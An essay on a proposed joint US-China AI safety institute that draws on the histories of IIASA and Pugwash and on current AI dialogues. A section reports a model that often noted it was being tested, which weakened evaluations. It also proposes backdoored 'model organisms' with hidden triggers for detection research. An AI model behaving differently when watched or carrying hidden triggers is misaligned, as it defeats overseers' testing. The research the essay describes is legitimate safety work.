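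Despite their titles, neither edition is really a ranking. The 2026 edition acknowledges that contributors disagreed about how to order the objectives. As with Raiffa's first programme, breadth made agreement easier, but it also let in subjects that the two countries could hardly study together. The 2025 edition calls for research on stopping unwanted distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's answers. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models, so a joint project would have both countries developing defences against something that one suspects the other of doing.

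Both editions therefore mark certain subjects as "areas of mutual interest". Song and colleagues define these as research and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. Under the 2026 definition, collaboration need only carry minimal risk for the developers. The difference could matter to an institute because developers may have no reason to share a topic even when sharing it is safe. IIASA's history suggests that members kept paying partly because they expected something in return.

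The 2025 examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which company safety procedures work. A country may also want to warn others that a new model could help criminals anywhere. Song and colleagues add that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive. The 2026 edition extends the label to hardware that can confirm how a country uses its chips, and to common standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It also calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern.

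Both editions compare this kind of sharing to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information while competing for sales. The comparison holds for motive, since a crash frightens passengers away from both companies. But unlike an aircraft accident report, a detailed report of how someone got an AI model to help with a cyberattack can serve as instructions for the next attacker, at least until the developer fixes the fault.

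Agents, somewhat like the food and agriculture project, are a practical subject that can include a more delicate one. A companion report to the 2026 edition sets out ten principles for managing agents, with examples of rules from the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. Businesses in all these places want agents they can trust with real work. One principle is that people must be able to interrupt a running agent. An institute could study interruption as a matter of commercial reliability, although it is also a central question in research on loss of control.

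### Five topics in order of sensitivity

The topics below are ordered by how much they would reveal or give to a rival, from least to most.

| Topic | What a partner would see | What a partner could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and danger thresholds | Failures that the other side chooses to report | Very little |
| Models that behave differently when tested | Small models made for the experiment | Better tests, and some hints for hiding faults |
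| Safeguards for open-weight models | Models that anyone can already download | Better protection, and some hints for removing it |
| Hardware checks on computing power | Details of chips and data-centre security | Possible ways to cheat on an agreement |
| Drawing out cyber and biological abilities | Weapons knowledge and national weak points | More capable attacks |

Incident reports and thresholds come first because each side controls what it discloses. Reports could wait until the developer has fixed the fault, or describe the type of failure without the exact words that caused it. Countries would probably withhold their most embarrassing incidents, but even an incomplete exchange would improve on the existing public databases, which rely on news articles. Thresholds require even less disclosure, because two governments can agree on how much help with a virus is too much without revealing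 how much help their own models give.

The second, more scientific topic is models that can detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result. When the testing organisation Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about how well the model was aligned. Researchers can study such faults in "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, much as medical researchers study mice with a disease. An American team could train a small model to behave badly only when its input contains a hidden trigger, and a Chinese team could try to find the fault. The teams could then swap roles, and neither would need the other's best model.

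This topic comes after incident reports because a dishonest developer could use the results to make a faulty model look safe. The institute could limit the danger by publishing its methods and letting each country keep its test questions secret. Both governments have a strong reason to want the research to succeed, because neither can trust its own companies' models if the tests do not work.

The third subject is safeguards for open-weight models. Song and colleagues noted that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful material could often undo the protections then available. Bengio and colleagues report that carefully filtering the original training data is currently the safeguard hardest to remove. American companies use Chinese open models, and criminals in either country can use them too, so both sides would benefit from better protection. The models are already public, so studying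 them gives away little. The knowledge that researchers want to remove is more sensitive, because testing whether a model can still explain how to make a pathogen requires someone who knows how. A joint team could develop the removal technique on a harmless subject, such as the rules of an obscure game, and each country could then try it on dangerous material at home.

Hardware checks rank fourth here, although Bucknall and colleagues put verification among the easier areas. They rated the whole field, including mathematical proofs about software and hidden marks that identify AI-generated pictures. They also warned that hardware methods could require deep knowledge of existing chips. The United States already limits what China may learn about advanced chips, so its officials would probably object to this part of the field first. A hidden flaw in a hardware check would also do more damage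 than a flaw in most other research, because it would let one side break an agreement while appearing to keep it.

Hardware checks may still be worthwhile, since an agreement on AI is hard to trust if neither side can verify it. Some designs do not depend on a particular chip, which would reduce what each side has to reveal. An institute could begin with those and test them on ordinary computers before anyone asked to enter a data centre.

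Cyber and biological tests come last. This is uncomfortable, because Bengio and colleagues say that improving tests of dangerous abilities could be critical within months. An institute that avoided the subject entirely would repeat the Council's decision on the law of the sea, with more at stake. It could instead have countries share results but not methods. Each country would run its own tests in secure laboratories and tell the other when a model had crossed an agreed threshold, without explaining how it found out. The other side would have to take the warning partly on trust, but it would have reason to take it seriously, since a false alarm would lead to little more than an extra round of testing.

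This order will not last, because a harmless topic can become sensitive when somebody finds a military or commercial use for it, and a sensitive one can become safe once everyone knows the answer. IIASA gave its projects limited lifetimes, and an AI institute would need shorter ones, with a new risk review before each renewal. For example, the instruction to think step by step began as a finding in an academic paper, but within a couple of years developers began building the same idea into their most advanced models. A council that had approved the subject as harmless would then have had to reconsider.

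## Hiring, publication and spying

Besides agreeing on harmless subjects, the negotiators had to agree on how to select the scientists, which Raiffa remembered as a possible "showstopper." The Western members insisted that the director approve all staff. The Soviet and Eastern European members wanted national quotas and a strong say over which of their own citizens went to Austria. An AI institute would probably face the same dispute, and it would also have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies.

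### The director and the Soviet lists

The 1972 charter left hiring to the director, but it gave each member organisation the right to at least one research scholar chosen from its own nominees. The Soviet side used this right to submit long lists of names. Raiffa could pick from a list, and the Soviets could extend it if he wanted nobody on it. This compromise took about six months of intense debate. Raiffa thought Gvishiani liked the Western rule but was constrained at home.

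Raiffa could refuse people on the lists, but he could not tell from the lists who was good. In the early years IIASA's managers complained that Moscow was sending poorly qualified scientists. Raiffa began mentioning to Gvishiani in conversation, often on a walk in the woods, the people he wanted. Gvishiani never said yes or no, but some of the names later appeared on the official lists. Even in the early 1980s, managers found many of the Soviet staff too specialised for joint projects and not fluent enough in English.

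Whether Westerners came depended partly on who else was coming. The economist Tjalling Koopmans agreed to come because the mathematician George Dantzig had promised to. Dantzig was eager to work with Alan Manne, an expert on energy economics, and Manne, who also wanted to ski, would come if Koopmans was there. For the office staff, Raiffa preferred people who had no experience but were willing to try. Ruth Steiner, his first head of personnel, recalls this in a tribute in *In Memory of Howard Raiffa* (von Winterfeldt, 2016), along with her first job, which was to fire her own supervisor.

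By the end of his term in 1975, Raiffa no longer had to choose from a restricted Soviet list. He and his successor, Roger Levien, began to ask for particular people. McDonald explains that former staff could now recommend colleagues, and that governments had learned it was pointless to send unqualified people because they did not last and brought little knowledge home. The heads of research institutes still hated to part with their best scientists, so Levien invited the heads to Laxenburg to show them what their institutes could gain in contacts and travel.

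Soviet scientists often had little say in their own recruitment. One knew of IIASA from its publications but had never thought of applying before the State Committee for Science and Technology "summoned" him to join the institute's environmental research.

### Short contracts, one salary scale and one language

Raiffa gave no researcher a permanent post. He doubted that good Western researchers would move to Austria for life, and every permanent Western appointment would have required an Eastern one to balance it. He also could not judge in advance which Eastern candidates would do well. Most appointments were for one or two years, with a few of four or five. Levien, in *Science + Diplomacy and the creation of IIASA*, describes the policy as fixed short terms with selective extension. The Soviets wanted a minimum of two years, until several of their own appointments went so badly that Gvishiani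 accepted less. Short contracts also made the argument over lists somewhat less heated, because a poorly chosen researcher would soon leave.

All the scientists were on one salary scale, which followed pay levels in France, Italy and West Germany. Their salaries were higher than normal pay in Britain and Eastern Europe but lower than in the United States. Each member could add to its own citizens' salaries. The American academy did this for selected scientists with money from the National Science Foundation, and West Germany and Japan had similar schemes.

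The Soviet government instead took back part of its scientists' pay. In interviews decades later, one Soviet scientist remembered handing about half his salary to the embassy every month, and another about 70 per cent. The Polish academy also took up to 70 per cent of its scientists' salaries. These payments recovered some of the cost of membership, but they also kept people apart after work. Western staff recalled that their Soviet colleagues almost never joined them on ski trips or at restaurants.

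English became the only official language at Gvishiani's insistence. McDonald quotes an account of the first Council meeting by Rennie Whitehead, who signed the charter for Canada. Gvishiani opened by saying that arguments over language had ruined more international projects than anything else, so the institute would use English. He stopped the Soviet member after one sentence of Russian and asked him to try English. He then cut off the French member after a few words, joking that "if the Russians can speak English, surely you can". An American could hardly have made this speech without seeming to impose his own language.

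In 1977 Levien started the Young Scientists Summer Program with ten participants. Almost 100 graduate students had taken part by 1981, and by the late 1990s the programme had room for more than fifty each summer. It introduced researchers to the institute early in their careers, and the directors used it to find future staff. Tibor Vasko, who had signed the charter for Czechoslovakia, was the programme's dean for a time. According to an IIASA profile, he told the 2007 participants that the institute had managed to "tunnel" useful ideas through ideological barriers. The programme was the institute's only substantial success in training during its first decade, and Raiffa later regretted neglecting training.

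### A disclaimer in place of approval

The Eastern bloc members and Japan at first insisted that the member organisations approve every publication in advance, which might have left papers waiting for a dozen academies to read them. The founders instead agreed that publications would carry a disclaimer saying the views were the author's own. Raiffa also let scientists publish under their own names wherever they liked. IIASA checked only the studies it issued as its own, and the Council did not act as a review board.

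A disclaimer could reassure a government that a paper would not commit it to anything, but it could not settle objections to what the paper revealed or protect authors from trouble at home. Some authors censored themselves. A Polish scientist avoided discussing the martial law imposed on his country in 1981, and his Russian colleagues advised him never to speak about it. A British researcher wanted to introduce the study of risk, including its social side. A Russian colleague told him to leave out sociology when in Moscow and talk about where best to put a hazardous site, which officials would accept as a technical problem.

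### The unlocked office

IIASA did no secret research, partly so that intelligence agencies would see little reason to place anyone there. The director's control of hiring also helped discourage such placements. Governments had more influence over appointments at other international agencies in Vienna. As director, Raiffa also kept no confidential files and never locked his office. The institute's researchers used only open data, which made work on the Soviet Union harder because Moscow published little.

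Some of the staff almost certainly worked for intelligence services, and colleagues suspected Westerners as well as Easterners. Raiffa chose to tolerate this, which dismayed American officials. Former staff said he even picked assistants with known KGB connections, to show that he had nothing to hide. There were no secrets to steal, and confronting a suspect would have meant a quarrel with a member government, perhaps one that paid a third of the budget.

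McDonald thinks the Soviet and Eastern European agents were probably there mostly to watch their own citizens. Soviet scientists' memories support this. One said that people often followed him when he visited colleagues' homes in Vienna. Another, who moved into a new compound for Soviet citizens in 1985, assumed his flat was bugged and turned up the radio when he had guests. Raiffa's tolerance of the agents helped avoid conflict between governments, but these scientists had to live with being watched or suspecting that they were.

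### The Belozerov affair

In 1981 the British news magazine *Now!* reported that Arkady Belozerov, a Soviet official who handled IIASA's external relations, was involved in spying on North Sea oil exploration. Belozerov denied it but resigned immediately after talking to Levien, saying that even the allegations could damage the institute. He then returned to the Soviet Union.

That November the New Zealand newspaper The Press ran *Spy who outwitted — and outdrank — the K.G.B* (1981), about a Norwegian double agent named Haugan. It says that KGB officers posing as diplomats had arranged secret meetings between Haugan and a man named Beloserov, and that Norway expelled three of these officers. The name and the timing suggest that Beloserov was IIASA's Belozerov, but McDonald treats the case as an allegation.

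If the charge was true, Belozerov was after oil secrets in Norway, so it made no difference that Laxenburg had none. A post in external relations would have given him a respectable reason to travel and meet people. The affair therefore exposed a gap in Raiffa's approach, which gave spies little reason to target the institute but did not stop them from using it as a base.

The scandal also came at a bad time, because the CIA had recently disclosed how much American technology the Soviet bloc was acquiring. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) put computers first among the areas at risk. The CIA expected the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to step up their efforts, both legal and illegal. The institute could not answer a complaint about legal acquisition by pointing out that it published everything. National security became one of the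 stated reasons for the American withdrawal in 1982.

People who know the classified record of Soviet misuse of IIASA still disagree about whether it justified the withdrawal. Some told McDonald that it clearly did, and others called the record an embarrassment to American intelligence. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed classified documents in early 1982 and still believed that it should remain a member. Its judgement carries some weight because it had seen the documents, but it had also been defending its membership for months. A House committee doubted that anyone had fully evaluated the evidence. IIASA later rearranged its international computer connections, and in 1989 two security experts from AT&T Bell Laboratories inspected the site. McDonald learned that some of the institute's measures had helped to reassure Washington, but not which ones.

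### Scientists who wanted to stay in the West

Eastern governments worried at least as much about defections. Recruiting in Czechoslovakia was difficult because its government feared that good researchers would use IIASA to defect. Several Easterners approached Raiffa about defecting. He consistently discouraged them and took care that Soviet scientists did not overstay their contracts. McDonald believes that defections would probably have stopped the institute "dead in its tracks".

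Raiffa's policy was prudent, but it was hard on scientists who wanted to leave a dictatorship. Although he was an American running an institute in a free country, he did not help them.

### Paying AI researchers

IIASA's salary scale attracted Easterners because it paid them more than they could earn at home, even after the embassy took its share. The same scale would not attract Chinese AI researchers today. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek advertised research posts at up to 1.54 million yuan (about $210,000) a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, probably the best-paying government body of its kind, was offering £65,000 to £145,000 (a little under $200,000). American developers advertised safety research posts at more than $300,000, not counting stock. That summer Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

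No public institute could match the Meta offer, but it would not need to, because few safety researchers receive anything like it. Closing the ordinary pay gap would still be expensive. If the institute paid $150,000 a year and twenty of its American researchers could earn $450,000 at a company, counting shares, topping up their salaries would cost $6 million a year, about a quarter of IIASA's first planned budget in today's money.

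The top-ups should also come from a government or a foundation. Several AI companies would gladly pay a former employee's full salary, but that person might then have to report a fault in a model made by the company paying them.

Some researchers will accept lower pay to work at such an institute. In the 1980s the demographer Nathan Keyfitz chose IIASA over Berkeley despite a large pay cut, when the institute's survival was uncertain. For a new PhD graduate, a salary at the British institute's level would usually be a raise. A neutral AI safety institute would therefore probably attract many young academics and a few senior people who have already made their money. A summer programme would be the easiest part of IIASA's system to copy, because it needs only student grants and a few supervisors, and no company has to release staff.

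### Visas and permission to travel

Chinese researchers at an institute in a neutral country would not need an American visa for their daily work, but they would still need one to visit an American laboratory or attend many of the main conferences. Since 2020 a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that the US government links to China's military.

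China also limits travel, and staff at its state universities generally need permission to go abroad for work. According to press reports, in early 2025 the authorities told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and DeepSeek held some employees' passports. Beijing could therefore decide which Chinese researchers went to the institute, whatever the hiring rules were. Raiffa's compromise would suit this situation fairly well. China would propose long lists of candidates, the director could reject everyone on them, and short contracts would limit the damage from hiring mistakes.

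American researchers can travel more freely, but they would be taking a professional risk. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department prosecuted several academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. A 2022 law denies federal research money to scientists in foreign recruitment programmes that it classes as malign, including Chinese ones. Working at a Swiss institute with Chinese co-funding should not count as taking part in one, but few professors would risk their grants without a written assurance from Washington.

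It would also be harder to say which side a researcher belongs to. Many researchers at American AI companies are Chinese citizens. If one of them joined the institute, Beijing might regard them as a Chinese scientist poached by America, while Washington might worry about their loyalties. The institute would face a commercial version of IIASA's worry about defection, since a Chinese researcher could finish a contract and start at an American company's Zurich office within days. The institute could hardly forbid this, but the companies could promise not to recruit its staff until a year after they left.

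### Nothing secret to find?

IIASA's defence against spies would be weaker for AI safety, because much of the research is dual-use and a rival could use a published method to improve its products or weapons without needing a spy. American officials had a similar worry about legal acquisition in 1982. US officials now accuse Chinese companies of copying American models, which doesn't require a break-in either.

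The best reply is that open publication ensures both sides learn the same things. It was never meant to stop a rival from learning, and it leaves a spy little to gain except a few months' head start. Companies and universities already publish much of the same kind of research, so the institute would often produce a result sooner but would seldom be its only possible source. Publication also has a legal advantage, because American export rules exempt published research. Those rules can otherwise treat showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen as an export to China, even if it happens in Switzerland.

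This reply is convincing for most of what such an institute would publish, but equal access may not benefit both sides equally. A method that needs enormous computing power would help the side with more chips, and one that saves computing power would help the side with fewer. The Council would have to consider this before approving a project, because staff from both countries would already know the result by the time a paper was ready.

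Publication also can't protect what researchers remember from earlier jobs. A former employee of an American developer might know how the company trains its models, and a colleague with intelligence connections would have two years to ask about it informally. Few of IIASA's staff had such knowledge, because its founders had excluded military subjects. An AI institute could reduce the risk by recruiting mainly from universities for projects with mixed teams. Its location would also affect the risk. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in Zurich, so a spy employed at an institute there could look for secrets outside it, as *Now!* accused Belozerov of doing.

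Raiffa's open files would need one exception. If the staff discovered how to get a widely used model to give instructions for making a biological weapon, they could not publish the method until the developer had fixed the fault, and for those weeks the institute would hold a secret worth stealing. To keep such secrets few and brief, it could tell the developer the same day, restrict the details to the people who found the fault, and set a publication date in advance. Both governments should agree to this procedure before the institute opens, because they would be much more suspicious of secret files if they first learned of them during a crisis.

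## Private talks with a line to governments

While IIASA protected itself by publishing everything, Pugwash kept its conversations private so that participants could explore ideas their governments had not accepted. Participants then took the promising ideas home to officials. Pugwash has claimed that this method contributed to several arms control treaties. The accuracy of those claims matters because American and Chinese AI experts now hold similar private dialogues.

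### How a Pugwash meeting worked

A small group called the Continuing Committee ran Pugwash. By 1958 it had nine members, three each from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and it chose the place, the programme and the guests. Kraft and Sachse write that it chose guests largely on recommendations from earlier participants. Pugwash had no formal membership, and one invitation did not guarantee another, so the committee could quietly drop anyone who broke its unwritten code. In the early 1960s it came to see even Bertrand Russell as troublesome, and he became less involved.

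A conference usually lasted three to five days and took place in a good hotel. Participants circulated papers beforehand and argued over them in closed sessions. Afterwards they could use what they had heard but not reveal who had said it. This rule protected a Soviet physicist who admitted that an official position was weak, or an American who wondered aloud what Washington might accept. The committee also set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and arranged banquets, concerts and walks.

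From 1961 the conferences routinely included working groups. These allowed a few people who understood seismometers or radar to take one technical problem and work out what each side might agree to, while full sessions could discuss disarmament in general.

National groups connected the conferences with governments. There were ten by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. Each sent the committee an annual report and payment but had some freedom to run its own affairs. A group's usefulness depended on whom its members knew. Officials in London and Washington distrusted Rotblat and Rabinowitch, who therefore relied on better-placed colleagues. This became easier after the Moscow conference of late 1960, when Western governments began to see Pugwash as useful and to send their own people. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to Moscow, and within two months both were working in President Kennedy's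 White House. Henry Kissinger also attended conferences in these years, as did Solly Zuckerman, who later chaired the planning of IIASA.

Pugwash's leaders often said that scientists shared a common language and could set their national loyalties aside for a few days. Kraft and Sachse call these claims myths, but useful ones, because they gave people a reason to come and keep coming. Participants postured along bloc lines at every meeting, most of all during a crisis. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing just before the September 1961 conference in Vermont, which Rotblat remembered as gloomy.

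### Scientists chosen by the state

The Soviet participants only nominally came in a personal capacity. Their government chose them for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Czechoslovakia and China did the same with their scientists. The Western organisers knew that the Soviet government saw Pugwash as a way to advance its own interests.

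In 1961 the staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis that called the conferences a Soviet tool. The charge had some basis, because American participants could criticise their own government at the meetings, and some did, while Soviet participants had far less freedom to criticise theirs. The uneven criticism might have made Washington look like the only obstacle to disarmament.

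However, state control also made the Soviet participants worth talking to. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is still the fullest study of Pugwash and Soviet policy, calls this the "paradox of state strength". Few people in a centralised dictatorship could change policy, but a scientist whom one of them listened to could get an idea adopted quickly. American scientists could say what they liked, but they had to compete for attention with Congress, the weapons laboratories and one another. Independent Soviet dissidents would have spoken more freely at Pugwash, but they probably would not have changed Soviet policy.

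The suspicion still harmed Pugwash. American foundations preferred less contentious causes, and the American group eventually refused money from Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the first conference. According to Sachse, the last straw came in September 1960, when Eaton told a news agency that "his" next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three American members of the Continuing Committee responded most angrily. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* gives today's organisers advice that would have spared Pugwash this trouble, which is to look for non-partisan funders and avoid even the appearance of favouring the United States or China.

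### The sealed boxes and the 1963 test ban

The claim that Pugwash helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty rests mainly on one proposal about underground explosions. Seismologists of the time could not always distinguish these explosions from earthquakes at a distance. Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Moscow suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

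Scientists in official talks had already tried to solve the problem. According to the National Security Archive, experts from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and studied the main methods of detection, despite some disagreement about earthquakes. Relations had worsened by 1959, and an article in Physics Today describes how the experts disputed the data, theories and instruments, and interpreted the evidence along national lines. The Americans kept stressing the limits of any monitoring system. This casts doubt on the idea that scientists share a common language, although these experts, unlike the participants at Pugwash, were negotiating for their governments.

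Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Dyson (1962) described the August meeting in Cambridge as small, informal and concentrated on disarmament. The September meeting in London had a very different purpose and character. At Pugwash that year, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed the "black box", a sealed, uncrewed seismic station.

As the Federation of American Scientists explained the plan, the two sides would place these stations in the main earthquake zones. An international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and data, so the host country could not easily falsify the record. With instruments closer to the source, seismologists could identify more tremors as earthquakes, so inspectors would have fewer reasons to visit.

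Governments took up the idea within months. On 22 November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that the proposals had limitations but deserved careful consideration (Hansard, 1962). He thought the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but would not remove the need for verification. By 19 December the Soviet government had offered to put three boxes on its territory and give international staff access to them. A British minister replied that such stations could not identify every tremor, so some on-site inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

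The argument was then about how many inspections to allow each year. In January 1963 the Soviet Union agreed to three. The United States had wanted ten to twelve and reduced its demand in stages to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Neither side would go further, and by March the talks were stuck.

The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August 1963 avoided the problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests because the governments had not agreed on how to verify a ban. The treaty therefore did not include the boxes, and both superpowers went on testing underground for decades. American and Soviet scientists did not run seismic stations near each other's test sites until the 1980s.

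British Pugwash (2025) says that the 1962 meeting and the discussions that followed it "influenced the signing" of the treaty. That may be true indirectly, since the proposal moved the Soviet government to accept foreign-supervised instruments on its soil and gave the negotiators something to discuss during the winter. But the two sides did not reach the agreement it was designed for. The American magazine editor Norman Cousins also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev as an unofficial courier from October 1962 to August 1963, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both leaders a strong reason to want an agreement. The boxes are good evidence that Pugwash could place an idea in a government's negotiating position, but not that it produced the treaty.

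### How the case against missile defence reached Moscow

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited the systems each superpower could build to shoot down incoming missiles. The claim about this treaty is stronger because it concerns a Soviet change of mind and involves two identifiable people who may have helped bring it about.

In the early 1960s the usual Soviet view was that missile defences were good because they would save lives. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior physicist, argued this at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. American scientists there and at later meetings argued the opposite. If each side has 1,000 missiles and one builds a defence that can stop half of an attack, the other can count on only 500 getting through, so it builds another 1,000 to restore the threat. Both countries have then spent a lot of money, and neither is safer. The argument assumes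 that extra missiles cost less than the extra interceptors needed to stop them, which most specialists at the time believed.

The Soviet participants were well placed to pass this on. Millionshchikov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and headed the Soviet Pugwash group. Lev Artsimovich, who joined the Continuing Committee in 1963, ran the Soviet nuclear fusion programme. They also took part in a separate US–Soviet study group on disarmament, which had grown out of Pugwash and could go into more detail than a conference. Physics Today's *Arms control physics* credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government, and so contributing to the treaty.

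The Soviet government was slow to change its mind. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case for limiting missile defences to Premier Kosygin at a summit in New Jersey, and Kosygin rejected it. But when official talks on strategic weapons opened in November 1969, the Soviet delegation was ready to discuss such limits. The 1972 treaty allowed each side two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

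Evangelista gives the scientists considerable credit for this change, but Soviet leaders might have accepted limits even if Soviet physicists had not gone to Udaipur. The defences that the Soviets were building around Moscow had serious technical weaknesses, and in 1967 the United States announced a system of its own, so an unlimited race would have been expensive and hard to win. McNamara had also made the argument officially.

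The scientists probably mattered most by making the argument familiar in Moscow before the negotiations began. A Soviet official who heard it only from McNamara could dismiss it as an American trick, but that would have been harder when it came from the vice-president of his own academy. This could explain why the Soviet delegation was ready to discuss broad limits early, but it doesn't show that a treaty depended on Pugwash, because ordinary bargaining might have led to one later.

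A review forum on Pugwash's history at ISSF, a site for scholarship on international security, mentions a report in which Millionshchikov tried to justify continued state support for Soviet participation. The report is particularly valuable because Soviet accounts of what the meetings had achieved are rare. But Millionshchikov was seeking support, so he had the same reason to exaggerate as Pugwash's Western leaders.

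### Other claims and the problem of proof

Pugwash has also claimed influence on weaker evidence. In July 1964 its newsletter, Pugwash (1964), said there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal at the United Nations. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had suggested that the superpowers keep a small nuclear deterrent as an intermediate stage in disarmament. The British physicist Patrick Blackett had discussed the subject in Cambridge in August 1962. The newsletter's evidence is that the ideas were similar and close in time. But strategists in several countries were discussing minimum deterrence, so Gromyko's advisers could have found the idea without Blackett.

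The historian Kai-Henrik Barth calls Pugwash the most important transnational effort by scientists in the Khrushchev and Brezhnev years, and says it generated ideas that shaped the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Julian Perry Robinson and Martin Kaplan credit Pugwash with influence on the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Kaplan was Pugwash's secretary general, so he was not a neutral witness, but he would have known which officials his colleagues had spoken to.

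Other scholars are more reserved. Kubbig (1998) regards the Pugwash scientists as "icebreakers" who kept communication open during the Cold War and the Vietnam War, but says the sources also show the limits of the conferences. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of the meetings and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. The leaders preferred to settle sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and the committee's minutes are brief, so much of the evidence for the influence that confidentiality made possible is missing.

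Kraft and Sachse suggest that historians should worry less about direct influence and could treat Pugwash's long life as one sign that it was useful. That is sensible for historians, but a funder deciding whether to pay for an AI dialogue needs a stricter test, because organisations can survive for decades on habit and prestige. A workable test might be whether the talks produced a proposal that a government then took up. The black boxes can be traced this way, since historians can date the proposal, count its authors from each side, and find it in an official offer a few months later.

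### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Several private dialogues now bring Chinese and foreign AI experts together. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the most like Pugwash in their participants, who are mainly eminent scientists. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the United States and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of China convened the first meeting in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has also taken part. At each meeting, the participants sign a joint statement as individuals.

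| Meeting | Main proposals in the statement |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Governments should require independent audits of frontier models. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. |
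| Venice, September 2024 | States should prepare together for AI emergencies. Developers should prove that a model is safe before it passes a danger threshold. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | States should agree on red lines that they can verify. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. |

The first statement asked companies and governments to make expensive commitments to safety, and none did. No major developer has committed a third of its research budget to it. The red lines drawn up in Beijing seem to have had more effect. Two months later, sixteen AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised at a summit in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable. But the British and South Korean governments had been seeking such promises for months, so, as with Blackett and Gromyko, the resemblance does not prove that one influenced the other.

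The Shanghai meeting had more visible access to officials. It took place alongside the World AI Conference, a large event that the Chinese government supports and Premier Li Qiang opened. *World AI Conference Recap*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that Hinton discussed the subject privately with Chinese officials. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. Zheng had access similar to that of Millionshchikov and Artsimovich. Hinton's meetings show that officials were willing to listen, but not that they changed anything afterwards.

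The published statements also depart from Pugwash's usual method. Pugwash issued some declarations, but its most useful proposal came from six people working on a narrow problem. A statement that twenty scientists can sign in public has to be general. The conversations around the text may be the most useful part of the dialogues, but outsiders cannot easily find out, as with Pugwash.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

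The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held talks on AI and national security since 2019. Most participants are specialists in foreign policy and defence, including former officials. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side when the talks began.

According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), mutual interest rather than trust has kept the dialogue going. Both governments recognise that AI could start or worsen a military crisis by accident, and private experts can explore a subject before officials have a fixed position to defend. The two sides have also written a joint glossary, which matters because an agreement about autonomous weapons is worth little if American and Chinese generals understand "autonomous" differently.

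The dialogue's most plausible effect was on the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had been discussing the subject for years. However, the two governments had also held an official meeting on AI in Geneva that May, and the Concordia AI newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the agreement as a result of that meeting. Neither country was planning to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, so the leaders gave up little by agreeing. The private experts probably helped with the wording and made each side more confident that the other would accept it.

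The dialogue continued after the official talks stopped. The contest essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy collapsed. Pugwash similarly kept meeting through the Vietnam War. In both periods, private talks were easiest to continue when they involved no commitments.

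### The official talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years after May 2024. After President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors such as terrorists. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

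Chinese specialists published a good deal of advice that month. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to test models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. She warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insisted on reciprocity, because China would not accept a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined.

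Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the first dialogue took place in September during the eighth round of trade consultations. Holding the dialogue within trade consultations ensured that senior people attended, but it also meant that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that unrelated disputes derailed some earlier efforts and that others turned into airings of grievances.

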